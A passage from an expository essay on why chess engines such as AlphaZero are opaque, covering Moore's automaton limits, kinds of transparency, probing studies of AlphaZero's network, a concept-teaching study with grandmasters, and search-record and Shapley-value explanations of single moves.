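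Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity in computer simulations and machine learning does not come from the observer's limitations. If so, premise 2 is wrong about the cause of that opacity, but the conclusion would still hold. Suppose a network is opaque because of its size, which is a fact about the network alone. A network with 22 million weights is just as large when it is deterministic as when someone adds random noise to its outputs.

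### What an opponent can find out

The opponent, owner and designer of a game-playing program each have different access to it. The opponent sees only its moves. Edward Moore proved in 1956 that an observer who sees only a machine's external behavior may never be able to determine its starting state, even if the machine is deterministic, very small and fully documented.

Calude, Mills and Mills (2004), in *A Uniform Approach to Test Computational Complementarity*, set out Moore's example. It has four internal states, and one can picture it as a sealed box with two buttons and a light:

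| State | Light | Next state after button 0 | Next state after button 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | off | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | off | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | on | 2 | 2 |

The observer has this table but doesn't know which state the box is in. Any two states are distinguishable, meaning that the observer could tell them apart by pressing some sequence of buttons. If the box is in either state 1 or state 2, for example, the observer can press 0, and the light comes on only if the box was in state 1. To tell state 1 from state 3, the observer can press 1, and the light comes on only if the box was in state 3.

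Suppose the box is in state 1 and the observer has no hint. The light is off, so the box could be in state 1, 2 or 3. If the observer presses 0, the box moves to state 4, as it would have from state 3. If the observer presses 1, it moves to state 3, as it would have from state 2. After either press, two possible starting states have led to the same state, so no later sequence of buttons can tell them apart. Whichever button the observer presses first destroys the information that the other would have revealed.

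*Inexhaustible uncertainty* states the general result that there is a machine for which any two states can be distinguished, but no experiment can determine which state it started in. The observer already has a complete global explanation, since the table covers every case, but can't recover the starting state of a particular run.

The limit disappears if the observer has several copies of the box in the same starting state. Moore himself pointed this out, as Svozil notes in *Finite automata models of quantized systems*. With two copies, the observer can press 0 on one and 1 on the other. If the first copy's light comes on, the starting state was 1 or 3. If the second copy's light stays off, it was 1 or 2, so the two results together show that it was 1.

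An observer who has no table is worse off. In a teaching example from MIT OpenCourseWare, a student spends an hour pressing two buttons on a box and finds that one always turns a light off and the other always turns it on. The box could have thousands more states than the two this suggests, and behave differently after a sequence that the student never tried.

Moore proved that for any machine and any finite set of experiments, some different machine would have given the same results. Fields (2012), in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*, concludes that observations can show that a machine has at least a certain number of states, but never that it has no more. Scientists can still build useful models of what they observe, but they can't establish from the observations alone that a model is complete.

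An opponent who studies AlphaZero's published games faces much the same problem. Many different programs could have made every move in those few hundred games but played differently in positions that never arose. An opponent who plays a surprising move to test the program also changes the position, and can't take the move back to try another.

### What an owner and a designer can find out

An owner who has Leela's code and weights can read the program's rules instead of inferring them from its moves. The owner can also set up any position, copy the program and return it to the same starting state, so neither of Moore's limits applies. If the owner still finds the network opaque, it is for a different reason than the opponent does.

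A designer also knows why the parts are there. DeepMind's engineers could explain why AlphaZero's search chooses the most-visited move instead of the one with the highest average score, or why it gives a bonus to moves it has rarely tried. The programmers of the 2016 version of Stockfish could also explain why they included king safety in its scores. DeepMind's engineers could not do this for AlphaZero's network, because they did not choose what it would measure. A grandmaster who knows nothing about programming may understand one of AlphaZero's moves better than they do.

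Creel divides what an insider can know about a program into three parts. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the program turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the data. For AlphaZero, the answers differ between the search and the network:

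| | Search | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | DeepMind published the rules | Nobody can state the rules by which it evaluates positions |
| Code | Outsiders can't read AlphaZero's, but can read Lc0's | An owner can trace every multiplication, but the parts have no labels |
| Particular run | An owner can record which positions the program visited and when | An owner can record every intermediate number |

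The upper right cell is unknown because, as Creel points out, machine learning involves two algorithms. DeepMind published the one that carries out the training. The other is whatever procedure the training produced for evaluating positions.

Any of the three can be present without the others. Someone can know an algorithm without knowing that the code departs from it. Creel describes how cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey calculated the same quantity with two standard software packages, compared the results and found coding errors that nobody had noticed. A fault can also occur in a single run, and reading the code would not reveal it. For example, cosmic rays sometimes flip bits in telescopes carried by balloons. A flipped bit in one of AlphaZero's processors could in principle change a move, and the correct explanation of that move would be the flipped bit rather than anything about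 chess.

Functional transparency corresponds only partly to global explanation, and run transparency only partly to local explanation. A full statement of the rules by which the network evaluates positions would be a global explanation. But a complete record of one run isn't yet a local explanation, because it lists every number without indicating which ones mattered. LIME explains single predictions without revealing anything about the code or the run. Creel counts it as providing a kind of functional transparency, because it describes at a high level the part of the model's behaviour that is relevant to one case.

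Creel also warns against judging a model by the paths through it that are easiest to follow. A program might have one transparent path, which immediately gives an error message, and be baffling everywhere else. Similarly, if a move gives checkmate, anyone can see why AlphaZero's search rates it highly, because the result comes from the rules of chess and not from the network. An observer who looked only at such moves would wrongly conclude that AlphaZero is transparent.

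### Which features make a network opaque

An expert might not understand why a network turns inputs into the outputs it does, or how its training data led to its weights. These two kinds of opacity have different causes. One way to look for these causes is to take a small model that everybody understands, add one feature of neural networks, and see whether the model becomes opaque.

Several features that people often blame for making networks hard to understand also appear in models that are easy to follow. The toy model of house prices calculates with continuous quantities, as networks do. The toy evaluator is nonlinear, as networks are, meaning that an input's effect isn't always proportional to its size. In the evaluator, material stops counting when the king is exposed. The numbers in a network's middle layers don't correspond to anything in the input, but a small model that multiplied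 length by width and passed on the result would also contain such a number and still be easy to follow.

Size can make a system opaque. A decision tree with four million questions is unclear, even though each question is as simple as those in a clear tree with only four. On this view, the network's opacity about inputs and outputs comes from the number of weights.

Size alone is not quite enough to make a system opaque. A table listing the products of all pairs of whole numbers up to 10,000 has 100 million entries, but a schoolchild can understand it because a short rule generates them all. A large model is opaque if nobody has a short and accurate account of what its parts do together. Nobody supplied such an account for AlphaZero, and one may not exist.

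Opacity about training comes mainly from learning in steps whose order matters. Even with just two weights, the house-price model could be opaque in this way. If a program shuffled the sales at random, adjusted the weights a little after each one and kept no record of the order, nobody could later work out why the garden weight was 15,000 and not 14,800. Calculating both weights from all the sales at once would avoid this problem. DeepMind adjusted AlphaZero's weights 700,000 times, each time on a batch of 4,096 positions, and the weights at each stage influenced the games that supplied later positions.

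These two kinds of ignorance are independent. A full record of the training would not make the finished network easy to understand, and someone who understood the network completely might not know which games had shaped it.

### Calculating a move by hand

One reply is that AlphaZero can't be a black box to its owner, because the owner knows every weight. We can test this by imagining someone who uses all the weights and a chess position written as numbers to calculate the network's output with pencil and paper.

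A person working without sleep, at ten seconds per multiplication, would need about 450 years to do the 1.4 billion multiplications in one evaluation. A search of 800 positions would take about 360,000 years. The 32 million positions that AlphaZero could search before the first move of a three-hour game would take about 14 billion years, roughly the age of the universe.

Suppose the person lives long enough to finish one evaluation and gets a value of 0.6. The person has seen every number and carried out every step, so nothing about the process is hidden. The person could look up the result of the 900-millionth multiplication. But to find out whether the value would have been lower with White's h-pawn on h3, the person would have to start again and work for up to another 450 years. The person also couldn't tell from the very long list of numbers which pieces mattered most.

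Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar case. If a computer followed every molecule in a glass of water, it would produce "a mountain of computer tape", and a scientist would still have to find the turbulence or the temperature in it. In the hand calculation, the equivalent of temperature might be the safety of White's king, if the network represents that at all.

Creel argues that speed isn't the main obstacle to understanding a program. A programmer can always trace a program's path in principle, but tracing it may not reveal how the steps work together or how much each one contributed to the result. Humphreys had suggested in earlier work that a process would become transparent if someone slowed it down until a human could examine each step. The hand calculation supports Creel, because the person has unlimited time and still can't answer the simplest question about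 the position, so human slowness can't be the only problem.

Dividing the calculation among many people doesn't make it understandable either. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* describes how Gaspard de Prony organised the calculation of huge mathematical tables in revolutionary France. Each human computer had to understand only one step, but an expert mathematician understood the whole scheme and could check any part of it. A million people could share one of AlphaZero's evaluations and finish in about four hours. Each would know a few of the multiplications, but nobody would understand the whole scheme as the mathematician did, because nobody drew it up.

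The person could learn something by calculating many positions and comparing them. They might find, for example, that certain numbers in the middle layers always grow when a rook faces the enemy king. But this understanding would come from doing research on the network, not from the weights alone. Having the weights is an advantage over the opponent at the board because it makes such research possible.

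### Running the program again

The owner of a deterministic program learns nothing new by running it again on the same position. The toy evaluator will return −10 for an exposed king every time, even over a thousand runs.

Running the program again becomes useful when the owner changes the position. If the owner makes the king safe and the score rises from −10 to +3, the king's safety made the difference, because only a change in the input can change a deterministic program's output. If the program also used random numbers, the owner would need to run each version many times to separate the effect of the king's safety from the effect of chance. A deterministic system is therefore easier to investigate than a random one, though determinism alone doesn't make it understandable.

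This advantage is smaller in practice because real chess programs often don't reproduce their results exactly. The network is a deterministic mathematical function, but the program that runs it may give different results for at least three reasons.

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of addition can matter. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Real chips usually keep more digits, though the 16-bit arithmetic that Lc0 can use keeps only about three. Graphics processors split long sums into pieces, and how they split them can depend on the chip, the software and how many positions they process together. The same position can therefore get very slightly different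 values.

The search also runs in several threads, which are parts of the program that explore the tree at the same time. Each thread selects its path using the results available so far from the others, and the order in which those results arrive depends on tiny differences in timing. If two moves have nearly equal scores, a delay of a microsecond can send the search down a different branch, and the trees from two runs may then become increasingly different.

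Finally, the search usually stops when its time runs out, not after a fixed number of visits. In the earlier example, move A was ahead until about 150 visits and move B was ahead afterwards. A computer busy with another task might complete only 140 visits and play A, while the same computer without that task might complete 160 and play B.

None of this requires real chance. The whole machine might still be deterministic if the exact timing of every thread counted as part of its starting state. But nobody records that state or can restore it, so the owner can't rely on getting the same move twice. Language models have a similar problem. Even when a provider turns off random sampling, the same question can get different answers because the number of other requests the computer processes alongside it varies.

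An owner can usually get repeatable results by using one thread, a fixed number of visits, and the same hardware and settings. This makes the program play more slowly and leaves its network just as opaque.

Non-repeatability matters most when explaining a move the program has already played. A new search may produce a different tree, and perhaps a different move, so its visits can't be taken as the ones behind the original choice. The owner has to record the search while it happens. Schliesser compares this with aviation, where "black box" means nearly the opposite, a recorder that lets investigators reconstruct a crash. According to Schliesser, language models have no equivalent. A chess program can at least save its search tree, although the saved tree would not explain the network's evaluations.

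### A deterministic champion

If the human brain is deterministic too, the state of Gukesh's brain and the position on the board would have determined his choice of a dubious plan in the twelfth game in Geneva. But Gukesh, his trainer and his opponent, Sindarov, would have known no more about the reasons for that choice than if the brain were not deterministic.

In some ways Gukesh would be harder to investigate than AlphaZero. Nobody can copy his brain or return it to the state it was in before the game. A researcher could show him the position again, but he would now remember that he lost, so the experiment would start from a different state. In this respect he is like Moore's box when only one copy exists. Asking him questions may also change him. If a reporter asks whether he was worried about his king, he may start to think about his king, and the reporter can't go back and ask something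 else first.

A complete recording of his neurons during the game would solve the problem of access, but it would leave the researcher with Weinberg's mountain of tape. The owner of a network already has the equivalent recording and can make another at any time without disturbing the network.

In the discussion of Schliesser's essay, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran suggested that relying on a language model involves much the same opacity as relying on a human expert, and Schliesser agreed. Another reader doubted it, partly because people have far more background familiarity with other people than with AI. That is a good reason to expect a difference in chess. A trainer who looks at Gukesh's plan can guess what he was hoping for, because the trainer has had similar hopes in similar positions. The guess may be wrong, but it has a better starting point than a guess about 22 million weights. This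 advantage comes from the similarity between two chess players, and it would be the same whether or not their brains were deterministic. (Whether equally opaque people and machines should face the same demands for explanation is a separate question.)

If the brain is partly random, the same Gukesh in the same position might have chosen a better plan. Luck would be part of the reason he chose this one, as it is for the program that flips a coin. But that program is easy to understand because its rule is known, whereas nobody knows the rule for Gukesh.

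## What AlphaZero has learned in general

DeepMind's researchers have made two large studies of what AlphaZero has learned, using recordings of the numbers inside its network. In one, they looked for ideas that chess players already have, such as king safety. In the other, they looked for ideas that players may not have, and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

The search for familiar ideas began with *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), a preprint co-written by Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) published a shorter version in a journal under the same title. Both versions study the network on its own, without the tree search.

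### Reading a concept out of the network

The main tool is the probe, a small model that estimates a human concept from a network's internal activity. A concept here is any rule that assigns a number to a position. A simple one is 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. A more complicated one is mobility, which scores how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other side's.

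Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, one of the older versions with a hand-written scoring formula. McGrath and colleagues wrote 116 more themselves, including forks, pins and many details of pawn structure. For each concept, they did the following:

1. Calculate the concept's value c in up to 100,000 positions from human games.
2. Run AlphaZero's network on each position and record z, the 16,384 numbers that one layer produces (256 for each square).
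3. Find a weight for each of those numbers so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to c.
4. Test the result on 30,000 new positions.

Step 3 chooses the weights w and a constant b that make this quantity small:

average of (w·z + b − c)² + λ × (sum of the sizes of the weights)

The second term pushes most of the probe's weights to zero, and λ sets how strongly. McGrath and colleagues kept the probe simple because a more flexible one might compute the concept even if the network hadn't. Training the probe leaves the network's own weights unchanged.

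The score for a numerical concept is r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average. At 0.75, the squared error is a quarter of what guessing the average would produce. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy.

A probe can score well on a concept even if the network has learned nothing. For example, it can count White's pieces directly from the network's input. The network's layers can't add information about the position to what is in the input, but they can make that information easier for a probe to read. McGrath and colleagues therefore also trained probes on the raw input and on the network before training, when its weights were random. If a probe does much better on the trained network than on either of these, training has made the concept easier to read.

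### Where and when concepts appear

McGrath and colleagues repeated this at each of the network's 20 layers (counting each block as one layer) and at many points in a million-step training run. For many concepts, the scores stayed low until about 32,000 steps. Later in training, they rose steeply across the first layers and levelled off by about the tenth. From 64,000 steps on, a probe on the tenth layer could predict Stockfish 8's total score for a position with an r² above 0.75.

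The rise is gradual partly because each layer combines numbers only from neighbouring squares, so the network needs several layers to detect that a bishop attacks something across the board. McGrath and colleagues saw this when they broke each layer's activity into 36 patterns without using any human concepts. One pattern in the first layer tracked only diagonal moves of three squares or fewer. By the third layer, another pattern seemed to count how many of the opponent's pieces could reach each square.

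Most of the patterns in the later layers remain unexplained. The levelling-off at the tenth layer suggests that the second half of the network does something the list of concepts doesn't cover, perhaps choosing moves.

By contrast, scores for whether the opponent threatens immediate checkmate kept rising through the whole network. A few concepts about pawns never became readable, but this may be a limitation of the probe. Pawns are spread over many squares, and the penalty in the formula favors probes that use few numbers.

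The probes' mistakes were sometimes informative too. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In all 12 of those that the probe scored too favourably for White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish 8's formula can ignore such a capture because its search always continues to the end of an exchange. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through one, so its network has to account for the capture. The probe seems to have detected something that AlphaZero's network computes and Stockfish's formula leaves out.

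### Piece values and the departure from Stockfish

Probes show what someone can read from a layer, not how much it matters to the evaluation. To study that, McGrath and colleagues fitted a global surrogate to the network's value output v:

v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

The function tanh maps any number to between −1 and +1. In one version, the c's were the differences between the two sides in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Dividing each weight by the pawn's weight gives each piece's value in pawns.

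Beginners learn that a knight and a bishop are worth 3 pawns each, a rook 5 and a queen 9. *PAWN* (2026), a paper on piece values, traces this scale to the Modenese School of the 18th century. After 128,000 training steps, the values fitted to AlphaZero's network were close to these conventional ones. McGrath and colleagues show the fitted values only in a graph, but the earlier *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) gives 3.05 for a knight, 3.33 for a bishop, 5.63 for a rook and 9.5 for a queen. It used a similar method, but instead of the network's value output, it predicted the results of fast games that AlphaZero played against itself.

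These are averages over many positions, so they don't show whether White should trade a particular knight for a particular bishop, which depends on where the two pieces stand. An engine may be right to favour such a trade, but as *PAWN* points out, it is hard to extract the reason from its evaluation.

Another version of the surrogate used six of Stockfish's broader concepts as the c's. Material and space first had a measurable effect after 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 steps but became important only from about 32,000. ChessBase notes that the weight on material later fell as the weight on king safety rose, much as a human beginner starts by counting pieces and then learns what else matters.

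AlphaZero's treatment of material also moved away from Stockfish's. Stockfish 8's material score combines a count of the pieces with adjustments for the position. For roughly the first 100,000 training steps, this score became easier to read from AlphaZero's network, then harder to read from the later layers. Doggers writes in *How AlphaZero Learns Chess* that AlphaZero at first "follows" Stockfish's evaluation of material and later turns away from it. Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan had reached a similar view in their book on AlphaZero's games.

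The probe result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the score could fall for several reasons. The later layers might value material differently from Stockfish. They might also hold the same information in a form that a weighted sum can't recover, or have already used it and dropped it. The agreement with Sadler and Regan makes the first explanation more likely.

### Kramnik's reading of the games

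Kramnik studied the same training run from a chess player's point of view. McGrath and colleagues saved the network after 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 steps and had each version play the next. They gave Kramnik 100 games from each pairing, and he wrote his assessment before seeing any of their measurements.

The 32,000-step version won all 100 of its games against the 16,000-step version. Kramnik thought the weaker version had only a crude grasp of material and lost pieces in complicated exchanges. The 64,000-step version beat the 32,000-step version 79 times and lost once. He thought these two differed mainly in king safety, since the weaker version underestimated its opponent's attacks and overestimated its own. The 128,000-step version could judge which attacks would succeed. It sometimes accepted material its opponent had sacrificed for an attack, defended well and won with the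 extra material.

Kramnik, working only from the games, found the same order as the fitted weights, with material first and king safety later. He also saw that the network had been overestimating its own attacks and underestimating its opponent's. A larger weight on king safety doesn't distinguish between these two errors.

He also suspected that AlphaZero learned tactics before positional play. To test this, he chose ten sharp openings and ten quiet ones, and the researchers ran 1,000 games from each set for each pair of versions. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, AlphaZero gained 365 Elo points in the sharp openings and 343 in the quiet ones. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, it gained 152 and 123. McGrath and colleagues call this circumstantial evidence. That seems right, because the gaps are small and quiet openings lead to more draws, which make differences in strength harder to detect.

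### Present but unused

A network can contain a concept without using it. Suppose the toy evaluator were a small network whose middle layer holds material M and king safety s, and whose last layer calculates s × M − 10 × (1 − s). A probe on the middle layer would recover M perfectly in every position, including those with an exposed king, where material has no effect on the score. If the middle layer also held the number of moves played so far, a probe would recover that too, even if the last layer gave it a weight of zero.

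AlphaZero's network may have real cases of this. A probe can recover imbalance, Stockfish's adjustment for particular combinations of pieces, from the early layers but not from the last one. Imbalance also has almost no weight in the surrogate for the value output.

A probe may also detect something that merely accompanies the concept. McGrath and colleagues say that their method measures correlation, not causation. The usual remedy is to change the concept, hold everything else fixed and see whether the output changes, but chess concepts are hard to separate. If a queen is shielding its own king from a rook, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check, so the experimenter changes two concepts at once. The experimenter could instead alter the numbers inside the network, but this might push it into a state that no real position produces, where its output could be meaningless.

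Pálsson (2024), in the Reykjavík University doctoral thesis *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, found only a moderate correlation between a concept's probe score and its importance. Ranking concepts by how well a probe can detect them is therefore an unreliable guide to which ones drive a network's evaluations. For chess, Pálsson studied the neural network in newer versions of Stockfish, so the correlation for AlphaZero could be higher or lower.

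### Concepts from the search

Probes can find only the concepts that someone thought to test. Kramnik told Doggers that AlphaZero seemed to find meaning in certain patterns that "make little sense for humans", and that people might be missing something important. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find such patterns by starting from AlphaZero's choices. The 2025 journal version is titled *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

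They looked for positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. In each position they ran the tree search and took the line of play it favoured, together with lines it had explored and rated lower. They then ran the network on the positions along each line and looked for a concept vector v, a list of weights on one layer's numbers, that satisfied

v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every depth

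where z⁺ is the layer's activity along the favoured line and z⁻ its activity at the same depth along a rejected line. In other words, whatever v measures must be at least as strong in the line AlphaZero preferred. If the point of a plan is to prevent something, the inequality runs the other way. Among the vectors that fit, they chose the one with the smallest total weight, so that most of the weights would be zero. (A vector of nothing but zeros also satisfies the inequality as printed, so in practice the method has to require some gap between the two sides.)

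This produced many vectors, but many of them represented familiar ideas or fitted only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered the vectors in two ways.

The researchers first filtered the concepts by testing whether each one could be taught. For each concept's vector, they collected other positions in which the vector separated the favoured line from a rejected one. They chose as the student an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished version on the best move in fewer than 20% of those positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. The student improved much less when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

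The other filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activity on AlphaZero's games and on grandmasters' games, and extracted a set of basic patterns from each. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns reconstructed it more accurately than the human ones, however many patterns they used. This removed a further 27.1%, so about 17 of 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

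A concept that passes the test is better represented in AlphaZero's games than in human ones, but a grandmaster may already have thought of it. The researchers accept that any new chess idea will resemble known ones, such as sacrificing material for long-term pressure.

They also tested whether concept vectors can influence the network's moves, using puzzles that people had already sorted by strategic theme, with 100 positions per theme. They shifted a layer's numbers slightly towards the vector for a theme and counted how often the policy's top move solved the puzzle. The shift could raise the success rate, and the most accurate vectors helped most. This is better evidence than a probe score that the network uses the concepts, but the test covered only the labelled themes, not the new concepts that the grandmasters later studied.

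### Teaching four grandmasters

Kramnik, Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave took part, about a year before Gukesh became world champion. Each worked on three or four concepts, mostly different from the others'. They first solved four puzzles per concept. Next they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues published the scores without names:

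| Grandmaster | Before study | After study | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |
| Together | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | 22 |

(The published table gives the fourth player's gain as 6, which would be right for 7 out of 16.)

All four grandmasters improved, but the numbers are very small. The fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. Across the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. The average is correct, since 11 extra puzzles over 13 concepts comes to 0.85, but the standard error looks too small. Scores change by whole puzzles, so eight rises, three ties and two falls with a net gain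 of 11 must give a standard error of at least 0.3. If one counts only rises and falls, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen by chance about 11% of the time.

The study also had no control group. The researchers divided the puzzles at random into small sets, so the grandmasters might have improved because the second set was easier by chance. Or they might have learned from the first round that the answer was usually a strange-looking move, and started looking for one.

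Schut and colleagues discuss both possibilities. They answer the second by arguing that players at this level already search routinely for unobvious ideas, so a hint to do so should affect them less than it would affect weaker players. They admit that they don't know how large the effect was and describe the result as only a proof of concept.

This answer is reasonable but incomplete. Top players already look for surprising moves, but they also have to decide when to trust one, and seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions could change how they decide without teaching them any particular concept. A better test would have had some grandmasters study AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions before solving the same final puzzles. The researchers made this comparison for the student network. Because so few players of this strength were available, they chose to cover more concepts instead of including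 a comparison group of grandmasters.

The scoring may also have missed some learning. In the final round, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one, which counted as wrong.

### From many positions to one move

In the earlier example, AlphaZero pushed a pawn to d5 instead of another to c6. If a probe applied to the position before the move indicated that Black's king was in danger, we could fairly say that the network carried information about that danger, and that its evaluations across many positions depend on something like king safety. An attack on the king would then be a reasonable guess about the purpose of d5.

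The probe's reading doesn't show that the king's danger decided the move. It describes the position before either pawn has moved, so it is the same for d5 and c6. Someone could apply the probe to the positions after each move, but many other concepts would change as well. The surrogate's weights are averages, so they would not show which change mattered here. The search also influenced the choice, and the probes don't measure it.

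Knowing which concepts AlphaZero has learned in general is not enough to predict its move in a particular position. McGrath and colleagues found that concepts appeared at about the same points in training, and in about the same layers, in a second run as in the first. Yet four runs differed sharply on a famous position in the Ruy Lopez opening, where Black can bring out a knight to f6 or push a pawn to a6. Two of the finished networks gave the knight move a policy probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the pawn move nearly as much. Both moves are good, and a network that takes account of material, mobility and king safety could choose either.

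Schut and colleagues come closer to explaining a single choice, because they compare the lines of play AlphaZero preferred with those it rejected. But a concept vector has 16,384 weights, and the lines from one position supply far fewer conditions than that, so many different vectors would fit. The method picks the vector with the least total weight, which may not be the one that determined the choice. It also looks for only one concept per plan, though the researchers note that a plan may involve several.

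In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster developed White's bishop to e3. AlphaZero first put it on g5, so that Black would attack it by moving a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The researchers describe the concept behind this puzzle as improving one's own pieces and restricting the opponent's while exploiting tactical weaknesses. But the grandmaster's move improves the bishop too, so this description doesn't explain why AlphaZero preferred g5.

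The reason is the pawn on h6. In one of the main lines, White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight. With Black's pawn on h6, the black king is vulnerable and White stands better, but without it White has a losing position. Schut and colleagues found this by comparing the same line with and without the pawn, not from the concept vector.

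## Why an engine prefers one move

Schut and colleagues needed expert analysis to explain AlphaZero's bishop move to g5 in a single puzzle. Other researchers have tried to explain single moves automatically, using the engine's search record, the pieces on the board, or the positions that two candidate moves lead to.

### The search record

An engine's search record includes its principal variation and, in programs like AlphaZero, the visit counts. When the principal variation ends in checkmate, it explains most of what a reader wants to know, because the rules decide who has won. But most lines end in an ordinary position to which the engine gives a value such as 0.6. The record contains that value but doesn't show what about the position produced it.

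The principal variation explains less of AlphaZero's choice than of Stockfish's, because AlphaZero averages the evaluations from its search, while Stockfish relies on the one at the end of the line. If a move has 600 visits and a ten-ply principal variation, that line accounts for about ten of the 600 evaluations in the average.

A reader can still tell from the record whether the policy or the evaluations further down the tree decided a move, which they could not tell from the move alone. In the earlier example, AlphaZero would have played move A after 99 visits because of the policy, but move B after 800 because of the evaluations.

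The record contains much less about moves that the search ignored. In that example, thirty moves had no visits. If someone asks why AlphaZero didn't play one of them, the record shows only that the policy gave it a probability of 1% and the search never tried it.

*Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for answering such questions. A language model identifies which position and move the question is about, and a rule-based check tests whether the saved search tree holds enough evidence. If it doesn't, the program searches further from that point. The language model then writes an answer from the visit counts, values and risks.

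They tested the system on 21 questions about FrozenLake, a small game in which a program crosses slippery ice without falling into holes. Fifteen of the 21 answers mentioned all the evidence they should have. But mentioning the evidence doesn't guarantee a coherent answer. One sample answer gives the risk of moving down as 34.1% and, a few lines later, as 78.4%.

The extra search can show how good the neglected move is, but the program did not have that information when it chose. Whatever the search finds, the program passed over the move because the policy gave it a low probability.

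Users of ordinary engines face a similar problem when they ask for several best lines side by side. Stockfish's FAQ advises against using this setting because the extra lines take resources away from finding the best move. The alternatives displayed therefore come from a slightly weaker search than the one that normally chooses the move.

Other papers try to explain the search in words. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (2025) describes a program that compares a move's statistics with those of other moves and prints reasons for and against it. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) uses a language model to turn a tree of engine moves into a short plan that another player could follow. Such a plan is easier to use than a list of moves, but a player who follows it to the end may still not know why the final position is good.

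### Dividing a score among the pieces

One way to explain why a position has a good score is to divide the score among the pieces. This is called an attribution, and the best-known method uses Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory.

Suppose an engine gives White a score of 0 without a certain rook and bishop, 5 with the rook alone, 3 with the bishop alone and 10 with both. To calculate the Shapley values, put the pieces on the board in every possible order and average what each one adds:

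| Order | Rook adds | Bishop adds |
|---|---|---|
| Rook first | 5 | 5 |
| Bishop first | 7 | 3 |
| Average | 6 | 4 |

The shares of 6 and 4 add up to the full score of 10. But the two pieces are worth only 5 + 3 = 8 separately, so the other 2 points exist only when both are present, perhaps because they attack the same square. The Shapley values split those points equally between the pieces. Another engine might score the rook alone at 6, the bishop alone at 4 and both at 10, with no extra points for the combination. Its shares would also be 6 and 4, so a reader who has only the shares cannot tell the two engines apart.

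For n pieces, the share of piece i is

Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of pieces other than i, f is the score, and |S| is the number of pieces in S. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the pieces in which exactly those in S come before i.

In *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, Spinnato (2025) applied SHAP, a widely used method for estimating Shapley values, to chess engines. He first converted the centipawn score s into White's chance of winning, 1 / (1 + exp(−0.00368 s)), so that a forced checkmate would not produce an enormous number. The starting point is a board with only the two kings, which counts as 50%.

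In one example, White has rooks on e4 and e3 against a black queen. Spinnato shows the evaluation for every combination:

| Pieces besides the kings | Without the queen | With the queen |
|---|---|---|
| No rooks | 50% | 1.7% |
| Rook on e4 | 98.3% | 27.7% |
| Rook on e3 | 98% | 28.3% |
| Both rooks | 99.7% | 50% |

Each rook's share is +28 percentage points and the queen's is −56, so the three cancel out. But the rook on e4 never adds exactly 28 points. It adds about 48 to a board with only kings, less than 2 when the other rook is on the board but the queen isn't, and about 22 in the actual position. Spinnato warns that a share is an average over many boards, not the effect of removing the piece from this one.

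A simpler method does measure that effect. A blog post on Lichess describes a command that calculates the value of each piece except the kings by removing it and running Stockfish again. In the rook-and-bishop example, removing the rook lowers the score by 7 points and removing the bishop lowers it by 5. Those figures are true of the actual position, but they add up to 12, more than the total score of 10, because each includes the 2 points that depend on having both pieces.

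Both methods require positions that may be impossible. Suppose it is White's turn and a black knight shields the black king from a white rook. Removing the knight leaves Black in check on White's turn, which the rules do not allow. In such cases, Spinnato gives the move to Black, and if the position is still illegal, he scores it as a draw. The knight's share then depends partly on who has the move and partly on an arbitrary score of 50%.

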